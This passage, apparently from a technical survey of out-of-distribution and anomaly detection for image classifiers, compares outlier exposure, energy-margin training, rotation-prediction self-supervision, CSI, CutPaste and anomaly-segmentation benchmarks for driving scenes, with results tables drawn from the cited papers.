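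| Training data | RMS error, temperature only | RMS error, with OE |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

Some calibration error remains even if the classifier is completely unsure, because the highest of K probabilities cannot be below 1/K. With ten classes, a uniform output still gives an anomaly 10% confidence. Rescaling the MSP to (MSP − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) makes zero confidence possible, and together with OE it reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 6.7%. The paper also reports better calibration from training with OE from scratch, but its figures, 9.50% and 6.15%, are identical to the FPR95 values and are probably a copying mistake.

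The size of the improvement depends on the half-and-half mixture. If anomalies are rare, nearly all predictions are on normal images, where OE can make confidence less useful. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (*OpenMix*, 2023) tested whether the MSP could distinguish a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on ordinary CIFAR images. OE lowered the AUROC for all three network designs on both datasets, by up to 2.1 percentage points, and raised the FPR95 by 4 to 9 points. They found that OE also lowers the classifier's confidence in its correct predictions, which makes them harder to distinguish from its mistakes.

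## Choosing the auxiliary outliers and the training target

Outlier exposure requires choosing which outliers to train on and what the classifier should output for them. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used large collections of real images or text as outliers and trained the classifier to output a uniform distribution over the classes for them. Later methods mostly change either the outliers or the target.

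### Realism, variety and size

Adding noise to the training images is the easiest way to get outliers, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new anomalies no better than before.

The variety of the outliers also matters. The average AUPR of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. More classes normally mean more images too, so this result alone does not separate the effect of variety from that of size.

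Outlier exposure (OE) worked almost as well with only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images as with the roughly 800,000 used in many of the main experiments. But it hardly improved on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) baseline when the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier came from CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training images but only ten classes.

The exact source seems to matter less if the data are varied. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

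Outliers can also be too easy to recognise. If every Wikipedia sentence contained formatting that never appears in a film review, the classifier could minimise its loss by relying on that formatting, without learning anything about unfamiliar reviews. In the text experiments, processing the outliers to look more like the training data improved detection significantly.

### How few outliers are enough

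In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues tested one-class detection with much smaller sets of outliers. They treated one class of a dataset as normal, trained a network to separate it from random photographs, and tested the network on the dataset's other classes. They repeated this for every class and averaged the AUROC.

They compared an ordinary binary classifier with a hypersphere classifier, which turns each image into a vector z and treats exp(−‖z‖²) as the probability that the image is normal. A vector of length 0.5 gives a probability of 78%, and one of length 2 gives 2%. Normal images therefore gather around the origin, and an image far from the origin counts as anomalous even if no training outlier lay in that direction.

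With the full set of outliers, the binary classifier averaged 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes. The best earlier result on the ImageNet task was 91.6%, from CSI, which uses no outliers. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat that result. The hypersphere classifier did better with very few outliers, but the binary classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

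A single outlier can be useful, depending on the image. On ten ImageNet classes, the best single outlier gave the hypersphere classifier an average AUROC of 79.3%, while the worst gave the binary classifier 26.3%, far below chance. Liznerski and colleagues found these images with a search that used the AUROC on the test anomalies, so a practitioner without labelled anomalies could not do the same.

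These results may not carry over to a classifier with many classes. If the only normal class is "ship", almost any random photograph is a fair example of an outlier. A hundred normal classes cover much more of what people photograph, so a few random images leave most of the boundary undefined. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test and treated every class but one as normal, both methods needed more outliers. Even that test treats the normal classes as a single group, whereas a classifier trained with OE must also label them accurately. The 50,000 images from 2018 are therefore a safer guide than 256.

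More random photographs do not help if they are irrelevant to the task. On MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing defects such as damaged screws, the number of outliers made little difference, because pictures of things like cats contain little information about how a screw can be damaged. With the full ImageNet-22K set, the hypersphere classifier reached about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while a method built on pretrained features had reached about 99%.

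### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The creators of the collection that supplied most of these outliers, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, withdrew it in June 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and sexist slurs and that some of its images were offensive. The creators had gathered the images automatically by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. They considered the collection too large, and its images too small, to check by eye, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

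*AOE*, published in 2026, still uses it, testing a sample of 300,000 of its images alongside ImageNet-RC, a variant of ImageNet. For its main CIFAR experiments, the paper follows the OpenOOD benchmark and uses Tiny ImageNet-597, which shares no classes with the CIFAR datasets or the test anomalies. For ImageNet-200, it uses the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as outliers.

Auxiliary outliers and test images may not be independent even if they share no classes. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and a 5% false alarm rate, OE lowers the miss rate from 54.8% to 30.7% on near-OOD images, but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on far-OOD images. Some of this difference is probably because the near-OOD group includes Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from the same source as the outliers.

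*GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that OE can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier used in training. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly describes detectors that overfit the differences in appearance between datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that training a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet-597 as outliers did not improve its detection of MNIST digits.

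### Training a gap in the energy

A uniform target makes an outlier's logits equal but does not control their height, so it leaves the energy free to vary. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the energy directly, adding this penalty to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.1:

average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over the training data + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over the outliers

The first term penalises training images whose energy is above m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. Suppose m_in is −23 and m_out is −5. A training image with an energy of −11.2 has a penalty of 11.8², or 139, and an outlier with an energy of −7.1 has a penalty of 2.1², or 4.4. Training stops penalising them once the gap between them has grown from 4.1 to at least 18. (The paper appears to print the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round. With those values, neither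 image would have a penalty.)

With the same outliers and training schedule as OE, the method of Liu and colleagues had an average miss rate of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for OE, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1%. Its classification error stayed close to that of OE. But the two methods differed in score as well as loss, since the OE classifier used the MSP. In the *AOE* experiments, replacing the MSP with energy after ordinary OE training lowered the CIFAR-100 miss rate on far-OOD images from 54.8% to 50.6%, so some of the gain over OE may come from the score.

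### Mining hard outliers

Most random images are easy to distinguish from the training data, so a classifier soon stops learning from them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, select harder ones during training. Their classifier has an extra class for outliers, and the probability of that class is the anomaly score. Each epoch on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the outlier collection and score them with the current classifier.
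2. Sort them from the lowest anomaly score to the highest, so that the candidates most easily mistaken for normal images come first.
3. Skip the first 50,000 and train on the next 100,000.

The skipped images are the hardest ones. Some of them probably show known classes, since an unlabelled web collection contains many dogs and trucks, and training on those as outliers would do harm. For CIFAR-100, which has more classes to confuse with the outliers, the setting that performed best on validation data skipped 200,000 images. Training on the easiest quarter made detection worse on every dataset.

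The new method missed 1.7% of unaltered anomalies on CIFAR-10 and 32.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 49.2% for OE. These gains can't all be attributed to mining, because the method also adds the outlier class and trains on outliers altered to look normal. The effect of mining is clearer under attack. When Chen and colleagues made small pixel changes to the CIFAR-10 test anomalies to lower their scores, OE missed 99.9% of them and the new method missed 20.6%. The same training with randomly chosen outliers missed about 24 percentage points more than training with mined outliers.

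Hard outliers improve the detection of some anomalies but not all. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight in 2018, the classifier became better at detecting the hardest anomalies but slightly worse at detecting noise. In the single-outlier experiments, the worst outliers to train on often had colours similar to those of the normal class. A mixture of hard and ordinary outliers is probably safer when the anomalies could be of any kind.

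### Making outliers instead of collecting them

Some applications have no suitable outlier dataset. VOS, which *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* summarises, generates outliers as internal network features rather than as images. It estimates the distribution of each class's features and samples outliers where that distribution has low probability.

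Suppose a class has a single feature that follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The least likely 1% of values, those below 4.8 or above 15.2, become the outliers. Unlike random photographs, they are close to the class by design. But real features need not follow a bell curve, so a point that is unlikely under the fitted curve may be an ordinary member of the class. A later variant drops the assumption about the shape of the distribution.

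Image generators, such as the GAN that Lee and colleagues used in 2017, have a similar problem. A generator that makes realistic images close to the training data will sometimes produce a realistic dog. If dogs are a training class, using that image as an outlier trains the classifier to be less confident on real dogs.

MixOE avoids this by blending a training image with a real outlier and adjusting the label to match. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the blend as

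x̃ = λ · x_in + (1 − λ) · x_out

With λ = 0.7 and ten classes, a blend of a dog image and an outlier has a target of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.03 for every other class, so confidence should fall gradually as an image moves away from the class. This did not help in the *AOE* comparison on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC on near-OOD images was 88.7% for MixOE, 94.8% for plain OE and 88.0% for the MSP.

### Learning from the inputs a system receives

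Outliers collected in advance may look nothing like the anomalies a system later encounters. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to OE and proposes adapting the detector while it is in use. A deployed system receives the kinds of anomaly it needs to detect, but they are unlabeled and mixed with normal inputs. According to *OODD* (2025), SCONE learns from such a mixture by assigning provisional labels, or pseudo-labels.

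A simple version would take every input the current detector flags, label it an outlier, and retrain. When anomalies are rare, though, most alarms are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are anomalous, and the detector catches 80% of anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 8 anomalies and about 50 normal inputs. Retraining would then mostly lower the classifier's confidence on the more unusual normal inputs. It would also leave out the anomalies the detector missed, which would be the most useful for training.

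A person could check the flagged inputs before retraining. That costs labour, but 58 images are far fewer than 1,000.

### Whether the target should be uniform

The uniform target suits a classifier whose classes are equally common. If 90% of the training images show healthy patients, a classifier with no information about an input should arguably assign "healthy" a probability of 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target when classes are imbalanced, though they found the uniform target good enough for their datasets. With the new target, the MSP would no longer work as a detection score, because the ideal output for an outlier would have an MSP of 0.9.

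Another option is to give outliers their own "reject" class, as Chen and colleagues did. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison on plant diseases, treats this as a rough upper limit on performance when the anomalies are known and labelled in advance. In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues found that a reject class did worse than the uniform target. In the *AOE* experiments, a method with a reject class had a slightly higher AUROC than OE on most tests but was less accurate on the CIFAR classes.

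*AOE* replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the classifier's own output, the softmax of the logits divided by a temperature T. A uniform label assigns a school bus the same probability of being a truck as of being a cat, even though it looks more like a truck. The paper calls this over-softening.

Suppose a school bus gets a logit of 4 for "truck", 2 for "automobile" and 0 for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes:

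| Class | Current output | Uniform target | Softened target, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Automobile | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The loss pushes the truck logit down in proportion to the difference between output and target. That difference is 0.68 with the uniform target and 0.37 with the softened one. Training also adjusts the temperature T, using one term that rewards a flatter target and another that rewards a target close to the current output. In the experiments, T settled between 1.5 and 2 before falling slightly.

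The two targets are more similar than they look. The softened target is recomputed as the output changes, and for any temperature above 1, only the uniform output equals its own softened copy. Training on the softened target therefore still moves the output toward uniform, but in smaller steps that keep "truck" ahead of "cat" along the way. The theoretical argument for the softened target is also weak. It shows that uniform labels affect an upper bound on the separation between normal images and outliers, but the bound includes an unspecified remainder. Even if uniform labels lowered the bound, that would not prove that they reduce the separation itself.

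The experiments are more informative. These are the miss rates for a ResNet-18, using the version that trains the temperature and the network together:

| Training data | Anomalies | MSP | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
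| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE does better than OE in every row, but its gain is large only on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Random soft labels, which are unrelated to what an outlier shows, achieved about half of that gain, lowering the miss rate to 50.2%. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from not forcing the output to be exactly uniform, rather than from preserving the resemblance to a truck. With a WideResNet, the miss rate was 36.3% for OE and 35.0% for AOE, so changing the network helped far more than changing the labels.

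On ImageNet-200, training with auxiliary outliers does not improve far-OOD detection with either target. The AUROC is 88.2% with OE and 89.2% with AOE, compared with 90.1% for the plain MSP. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss but uses no outliers, reaches 93.3%.

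## Detecting anomalies by predicting rotations

Outlier exposure requires a second dataset. Self-supervised learning instead builds an extra training task from the normal images alone, with labels that a program can generate without human help. In 2018, Spyros Gidaris, Praveer Singh and Nikos Komodakis proposed a simple task of this kind, in which a program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and a network learns to predict the angle, which serves as the label.

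Texture helps little in predicting rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they don't show whether it is upside down. To predict the angle, the network has to learn something about the animal's shape, such as where its head and legs are.

A network trained only on dog photos to predict how far each has been rotated learns where a dog's ears, legs and tail should be. A truck has none of these, so the network has fewer cues and picks the wrong angle more often. The network's errors can therefore serve as an anomaly score.

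Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, checked that such a network learns features of the normal class. They trained one to recognise geometric changes to images of the digit 3, then adjusted the pixels of a 0 to improve the network's predictions. After 200 steps the 0 looked like a 3, while real 3s barely changed under the same treatment.

Some cues also work for unfamiliar objects, though. Grass is usually at the bottom of a photograph, whether the subject is a dog or a truck, so a network that relies on the grass will get the angle right for both.

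### A rotation head beside the classifier

In their 2019 paper on self-supervision, Hendrycks and colleagues added a rotation head to a CIFAR-10 classifier. This second output layer uses the same internal features as the class output and returns four probabilities, one for each rotation angle. The training loss is the cross-entropy for the class plus the cross-entropy for the angle, with the angle term summed over the four rotated copies of the image.

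Scoring a new image takes three steps:

1. Run the unrotated image through the classifier and compute KL(U‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the class probabilities. It is large when the classifier strongly favours one class.
2. Rotate the image by each of the four angles and record the probability that the rotation head gives to the correct one.
3. Average the negative logarithms of those four probabilities and subtract the divergence.

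anomaly score = −(1/4) · Σᵣ log p_rot(r | image rotated by r) − KL(U‖p)

(The paper prints a plus sign before the divergence. That would make confident predictions count as anomalous, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose a photograph of a ship and a photograph of an unknown object both get a probability of 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The divergence is 1.85 for both, so neither it nor the MSP can distinguish them. The rotation head gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9 for all four copies of the ship, so the average negative logarithm is 0.105. Subtracting the divergence gives an anomaly score of about −1.75. For the unknown object, the probabilities of the correct angles are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The average negative logarithm is 1.51 and the score is −0.34, so the unknown object ranks as more anomalous.

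The table compares this detector with the MSP of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Anomalies | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, rotation | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 99.0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| SVHN | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| LSUN scenes | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Places365 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
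| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Mean of all eight sets | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The paper recommends self-supervision mainly for difficult anomalies close to the training data, but in this experiment it helped much more with textures and house numbers than with CIFAR-100, where the false alarm rate fell by only one point. A close-up of a texture often has no top or bottom, so the rotation head fails on it. Pickup trucks and street scenes have a right way up, which a network trained on vehicles and animals can probably often find.

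Golan and El-Yaniv had tried a two-headed classifier a year earlier. They used the class head only in training and scored images with the transformation head. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and resized Tiny ImageNet images as anomalies, their method reached an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN. However, artefacts in the resized images make them easier to detect.

Rotation prediction also made classifiers more robust. Hendrycks and colleagues report that average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur, weather and similar effects rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. In networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, accuracy under attack rose from 44.8% to 50.4%.

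### Learning a single class

Without class labels, the transformation task is the only training signal. Golan and El-Yaniv combined flips, shifts and rotations into 72 transformations and trained a network to predict which one had been applied to an image. Their main score measures how typical the network's 72 probabilities are of its outputs for normal images. A simpler score, the average probability of the correct transformation, did only slightly worse. When they trained on cats and tested on dogs, or the reverse, the AUROC averaged 88.8%, while none of the five older detectors they ran exceeded 57% in either direction.

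Hendrycks and colleagues used 36 transformations, combining four rotations with vertical and horizontal shifts of −8, 0 or 8 pixels each. They replaced the single output with three heads that predict the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. The anomaly score is the negative sum of the probabilities given to the correct answers. With three heads and 36 versions of each image, a perfect network would score −108, and one that spread its probability evenly would score −33. If the correct answers get an average probability of 0.9 for a dog and 0.5 for a truck, the dog scores −97.2 and the truck −54.

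They then compared several one-class detection methods on CIFAR-10. One of these, Deep SVDD, is a version of the one-class support vector machine that learns its own features.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine on raw pixels | 58.8% |
| Deep SVDD | 64.8% |
| Golan and El-Yaniv's geometric method | 82.3% |
| Rotation prediction alone | 83.3% |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | 87.3% |
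| Rotation and translation | 90.1% |
| Rotation and translation with OE | 95.6% |

The new method did best on automobiles, at 96.9%, and worst on airplanes, at 77.5%, perhaps because an airplane against a plain sky gives few clues about which way is up.

Hendrycks and colleagues report a lower figure for the geometric method than the 86.0% that Golan and El-Yaniv published, and they do not explain the difference. The gap is especially large for automobiles, at 84.8% against the original 95.7%. With the original figures, the improvement over the geometric method is about 4 points instead of 8.

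They repeated the experiment on 30 ImageNet classes chosen to be clearly distinct, such as acorn, banjo and volcano. Rotation prediction alone had an AUROC of 65.3%. Adding translations raised it to 77.9%, and adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, raised it to 84.8%. The final version also predicted whether the image had been resized, and reached 85.7%. Changing the network's architecture helped about as much as adding translations, raising the AUROC of rotation prediction alone to 77.5%.

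On the same 30 classes, a classifier trained with OE reached only 56.1%. The paper concludes that self-supervised detectors can surpass fully supervised ones, but this baseline could almost certainly have been much stronger. Liznerski and colleagues later trained a binary classifier with a large set of outliers, and it outperformed every method in the 2019 comparison on both datasets, including the combination of OE with rotations and translations. Rotation prediction is therefore most useful when no suitable outliers are available.

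### Mixed results with many classes

The MaxLogit paper, from the same group, reports a negative result in its appendix. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra rotation head on all thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. Its AUROC was 59.1% with the MSP and 73.6% with MaxLogit, compared with 85.2% and 87.2% for a classifier without the rotation head. They concluded that the method "did not straightforwardly scale".

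Rotation prediction looks better in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On ImageNet-1K, it reached an AUROC of 90.0% on far-OOD images, compared with 85.2% for the MSP. The results may disagree partly because the 2019 appendix mentions only the MSP and MaxLogit, which ignore the rotation head's predictions.

On near-OOD images, rotation prediction beat the MSP for CIFAR-10 (92.7% vs. 88.0%) but not for CIFAR-100 (76.4% vs. 80.3%) or ImageNet-200 (81.6% vs. 83.3%). A network that has learned to predict the rotation of a hundred kinds of object can probably do so for many others too, so its errors are less useful for detecting unfamiliar objects.

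An experiment without class labels supports the same conclusion. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained a rotation predictor on all 30 ImageNet classes together. Its AUROC was 89.9% for textures but 52.6% for scenes from Places365, barely better than chance. Scenes have floors, skies and upright walls, as do the backgrounds of many ordinary photographs. Golan and El-Yaniv had also noticed that their detector performed poorly on varied classes. When the normal data were a CIFAR-100 super-class such as household electrical devices, the AUROC was sometimes below 60%.

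### Objects that look alike at every angle

The method also requires the network to predict the transformation correctly on normal images. If the normal object looks the same after a transformation, the image doesn't show whether it was transformed, so the network can only guess for both normal images and anomalies.

Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrated this with digits. They trained a network on 8s to recognise whether an image had been flipped horizontally, then used 3s as anomalies. An 8 looks almost the same when flipped, and the AUROC was only 64.6%. With 3s as normal data and 8s as anomalies, the AUROC was 95.7%. When they went back to 8s as normal data but replaced the flip with a 7-pixel shift, which is visible on any digit, it was 91.9%.

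The transformation therefore has to suit the normal data. On a dataset of textures, Tack and colleagues found that their detector performed worse with rotation than with no such transformation, and that adding noise worked better than rotation.

### Contrastive learning

Tack and colleagues' method, CSI, builds on contrastive learning. A contrastive network turns each image into a feature vector. It is trained to give two altered copies of the same image, for instance cropped or recoloured, vectors that point in similar directions, and to give different images vectors that point in different directions. The network therefore has to learn what distinguishes one dog photograph from another, which rotation prediction does not require.

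Standard contrastive learning usually avoids rotation, because treating a rotated copy as equivalent to the original can make the features worse. CSI treats the rotated copy as a different image and pushes their feature vectors apart. It also trains a small extra layer to predict the rotation angle.

The basic detection score is the cosine similarity between a new image's vector and that of the most similar training image, multiplied by the length of the new vector. A low score suggests an anomaly. For example, a familiar image with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 10 scores 9, while an unfamiliar one with a similarity of 0.5 and a length of 4 scores 2. The full method computes this score for all four rotations of the image and adds a term from the layer that predicts the angle.

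On one-class CIFAR-10, ordinary contrastive learning had an AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as equivalent lowered it to 76.5%, while treating them as different raised it to 91.6%. Predicting the angle as well raised it to 94.3%, so rotation prediction still helped. Tack and colleagues reran the earlier rotation-and-translation method on the same type of network and got 89.8%. The gains were similar on the 30 ImageNet classes, where CSI reached 91.6% compared with the published 85.7%, and larger on the CIFAR-100 super-classes, at 89.6% compared with 79.8%.

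CSI takes more computation. The networks trained for 1,000 epochs, and the best results average the score over 40 random alterations of each test image. Its advantage also did not hold in the labelled CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, where it had a near-OOD AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 92.7% for plain rotation prediction. They report no ImageNet results for CSI.

CSI also has trouble with symmetrical objects. Tack and colleagues list its ImageNet results by class number rather than name. If the numbers follow the alphabetical list of classes in the 2019 paper, CSI scores lowest on pillow (73.8%) and nail (75.6%), which can lie at any angle, and highest on ambulance (99.8%) and mosque (99.7%), which nearly always stand upright.

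### Cutting and pasting to find defects

A scratched bottle is still a bottle, and a network can find its top and bottom as easily as before. Rotation prediction is therefore a poor fit for industrial inspection, where an anomaly is usually a small flaw in a familiar object. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, replaced it with a task closer to the problem:

1. Cut a small rectangle out of a normal image, and optionally rotate it or change its colours.
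2. Paste it back at a random place in the same image.
3. Train a network to distinguish the altered images from untouched ones.

The best version also pastes long, thin strips that resemble scratches, and trains the network to classify images as untouched, containing a pasted rectangle, or containing a pasted strip. This resembles outlier exposure with artificial outliers made from the normal data. For detection, Li and colleagues discard the network's predictions and fit a Gaussian to its features on normal images. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the mean, as in the Mahalanobis detector but with a single class.

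They tested features from both training tasks on MVTec-AD, the dataset of manufacturing defects, and on one-class CIFAR-10:

| Test | AUROC, rotation | AUROC, cut-and-paste |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, mean of 15 categories | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Toothbrush | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| Screw | 35.8% | 86.3% |
| Carpet | 29.7% | 93.1% |
| One-class CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 69.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for cut-and-paste is for the version with rectangles only. Li and colleagues say one reason for the failure is that the screws lie at different angles, while the toothbrushes all point the same way. They suggest that training on rotation teaches a network about whole objects, while training on cut-and-paste teaches it about regularity, such as an unbroken edge or a repeating pattern. The reversal on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation.

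Choosing a self-supervised task therefore means guessing what the anomalies will be like. In this respect it resembles choosing auxiliary outliers, though it needs no extra data.

### Pretrained features and current uses

Li and colleagues also tried a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its features reached an AUROC of 96.8% on MVTec-AD without any training on the factory images, higher than cut-and-paste training from scratch. Fine-tuning with cut-and-paste added only 0.3 points. If general features work this well, there is less reason to design a special task for each kind of anomaly.

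Recent defect detectors often start from large pretrained networks. *SubspaceAD* (2026) presents a detector that needs no training and only a few normal examples, and compares it with AnomalyDINO, which uses features from DINOv2, a large self-supervised vision model. *Embedding Predictive Adaptation and Refinement for Multi-Modal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) adapts pretrained networks to factory data with a different self-supervised task, predicting the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Its detector then compares each patch of a new image with stored features of normal patches.

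Orientation still matters for these detectors. The normal transistors in MVTec-AD all face the same way, and one of the defects is a rotated transistor. When *SubspaceAD* used randomly rotated copies of a single normal transistor as its reference, the AUROC fell from 96.6% to 89.1%, because the copies made this defect look normal.

Rotation prediction is still used, but recent examples mostly use it to train general features. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) recommends it for pretraining networks on X-rays, CT and MRI scans before fine-tuning them on labelled data. *V-GIFT* (2026) applies it to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model receives a photograph and must reply with its rotation in degrees.

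## Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel in driving scenes

A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or building. Like other classifiers, it has a fixed list of classes, so it gives even a sofa on the road one of the known labels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network labelling a tiger as a person with high confidence. Anomaly segmentation tries to locate such objects by giving each pixel an anomaly score.

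A single score for the whole image is little help in street scenes, because nearly everything in them is familiar. In Lost and Found, a collection of road scenes with small obstacles, the obstacles cover 0.11% of the average image. The cars and buildings around an obstacle can keep the largest logit high even when the obstacle is unfamiliar. Even if the score correctly flagged the image, it would not show whether the object is in the car's lane or on the pavement.

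Segmentation networks produce a set of logits for each pixel, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and MaxLogit both work pixel by pixel. However, a pixel's logits also depend on its surroundings. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a network may mistake any large object in the middle of the road for a vehicle. In their example, the network confidently labels an oversized telephone as a car.

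### How the benchmarks put unknown objects into street scenes

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) cites US reports of about 150 deaths a year from lost cargo. *Lost and Found* (2016) provided over 2,000 annotated stereo images of real objects on roads. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the dataset contains 42 types of object, all recorded around Stuttgart. Detectors may train on many of them, and only nine objects are new at test time. Some of the anomalies are children and bicycles, which also appear in Cityscapes, the dataset of European street scenes that most of these networks train on.

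Fishyscapes, the benchmark by Blum and colleagues, pastes objects into Cityscapes images. Its Static version uses animals, furniture and other objects cut out of PASCAL VOC photographs. Researchers get 30 images for tuning and submit their program, which the organisers run on 1,000 hidden images. A Web version adds new objects from the internet every three months to expose detectors that have overfitted to the old ones.

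Hendrycks and colleagues objected to pasting objects into street images when they introduced a benchmark called Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) in the 2019 MaxLogit paper. A pasted object is often lit from the wrong side or turned at an odd angle, and software for spotting doctored photographs can find it. A detector could therefore do well without recognising anything as unfamiliar. Blum and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem and adjusted the pasted objects to match the street images. They also added a third test set of relabelled Lost and Found photographs, without the children and bicycles, to catch detectors that respond to the pasting.

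CAOS avoids pasting in two ways. For StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and placed 250 3D models of foreign objects in its streets. The simulator renders the object and the street together, so both have the same lighting and weather. Three simulated towns provide 5,125 training images with 12 classes, a fourth provides 1,031 validation images, and two more provide 1,500 test images with anomalies.

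BDD-Anomaly uses real footage from BDD100K, a large set of American driving scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues took the 8,000 labelled images and moved every one containing a motorcycle, bicycle or train into the test set. The resulting split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing.

CAOS has its own problems. The anomalous objects in StreetHazards include whales, pirate ships and a space shuttle, and the paper says that their sizes and positions may be unrealistic. They also include fire trucks, motorcycles and trailers, although "vehicle" is one of the training classes. A network that confidently labels a fire truck as a vehicle is arguably right, but the benchmark counts this as a missed anomaly.

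In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) criticise BDD-Anomaly for having only three anomalous classes and for labelling some ordinary objects as anomalies. They also object that networks trained on Cityscapes have seen all three classes, though this does not apply to a network trained on BDD-Anomaly's own training images. The classes are also very uneven, with 10,229 bicycles and 180 trains in BDD100K, so the test probably mostly measures detection of bicycles and motorcycles. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) also reports results on a variant that treats bicycles as known, which are not comparable with results on the original.

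Chan and colleagues built two sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 contains web images with animals or unusual vehicles, such as rickshaws and jet skis, anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road ahead. Its scoring counts only pixels on the road and treats any object there as an obstacle, so no one has to decide whether a van is a kind of car. The test labels are hidden, but detectors may train on any data, including outliers.

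The table combines figures from Chan and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Basart. The last column is the share of all image pixels that belong to an anomaly.

| Test set | Source of the anomalies | Images | Kinds of object | Test labels | Anomalous pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Real obstacles | 1,203 | 9 | Public | 0.12% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted cut-outs | 1,000 | 12 | Hidden | About 2% |
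| StreetHazards | Rendered 3D models | 1,500 | 250 | Public | – |
| BDD-Anomaly | Withheld classes | 810 | 3 | Public | 0.83% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Real web photographs | 100 | 26 | Hidden | 13.83% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Real obstacles | 327 | 31 | Hidden | 0.12% |

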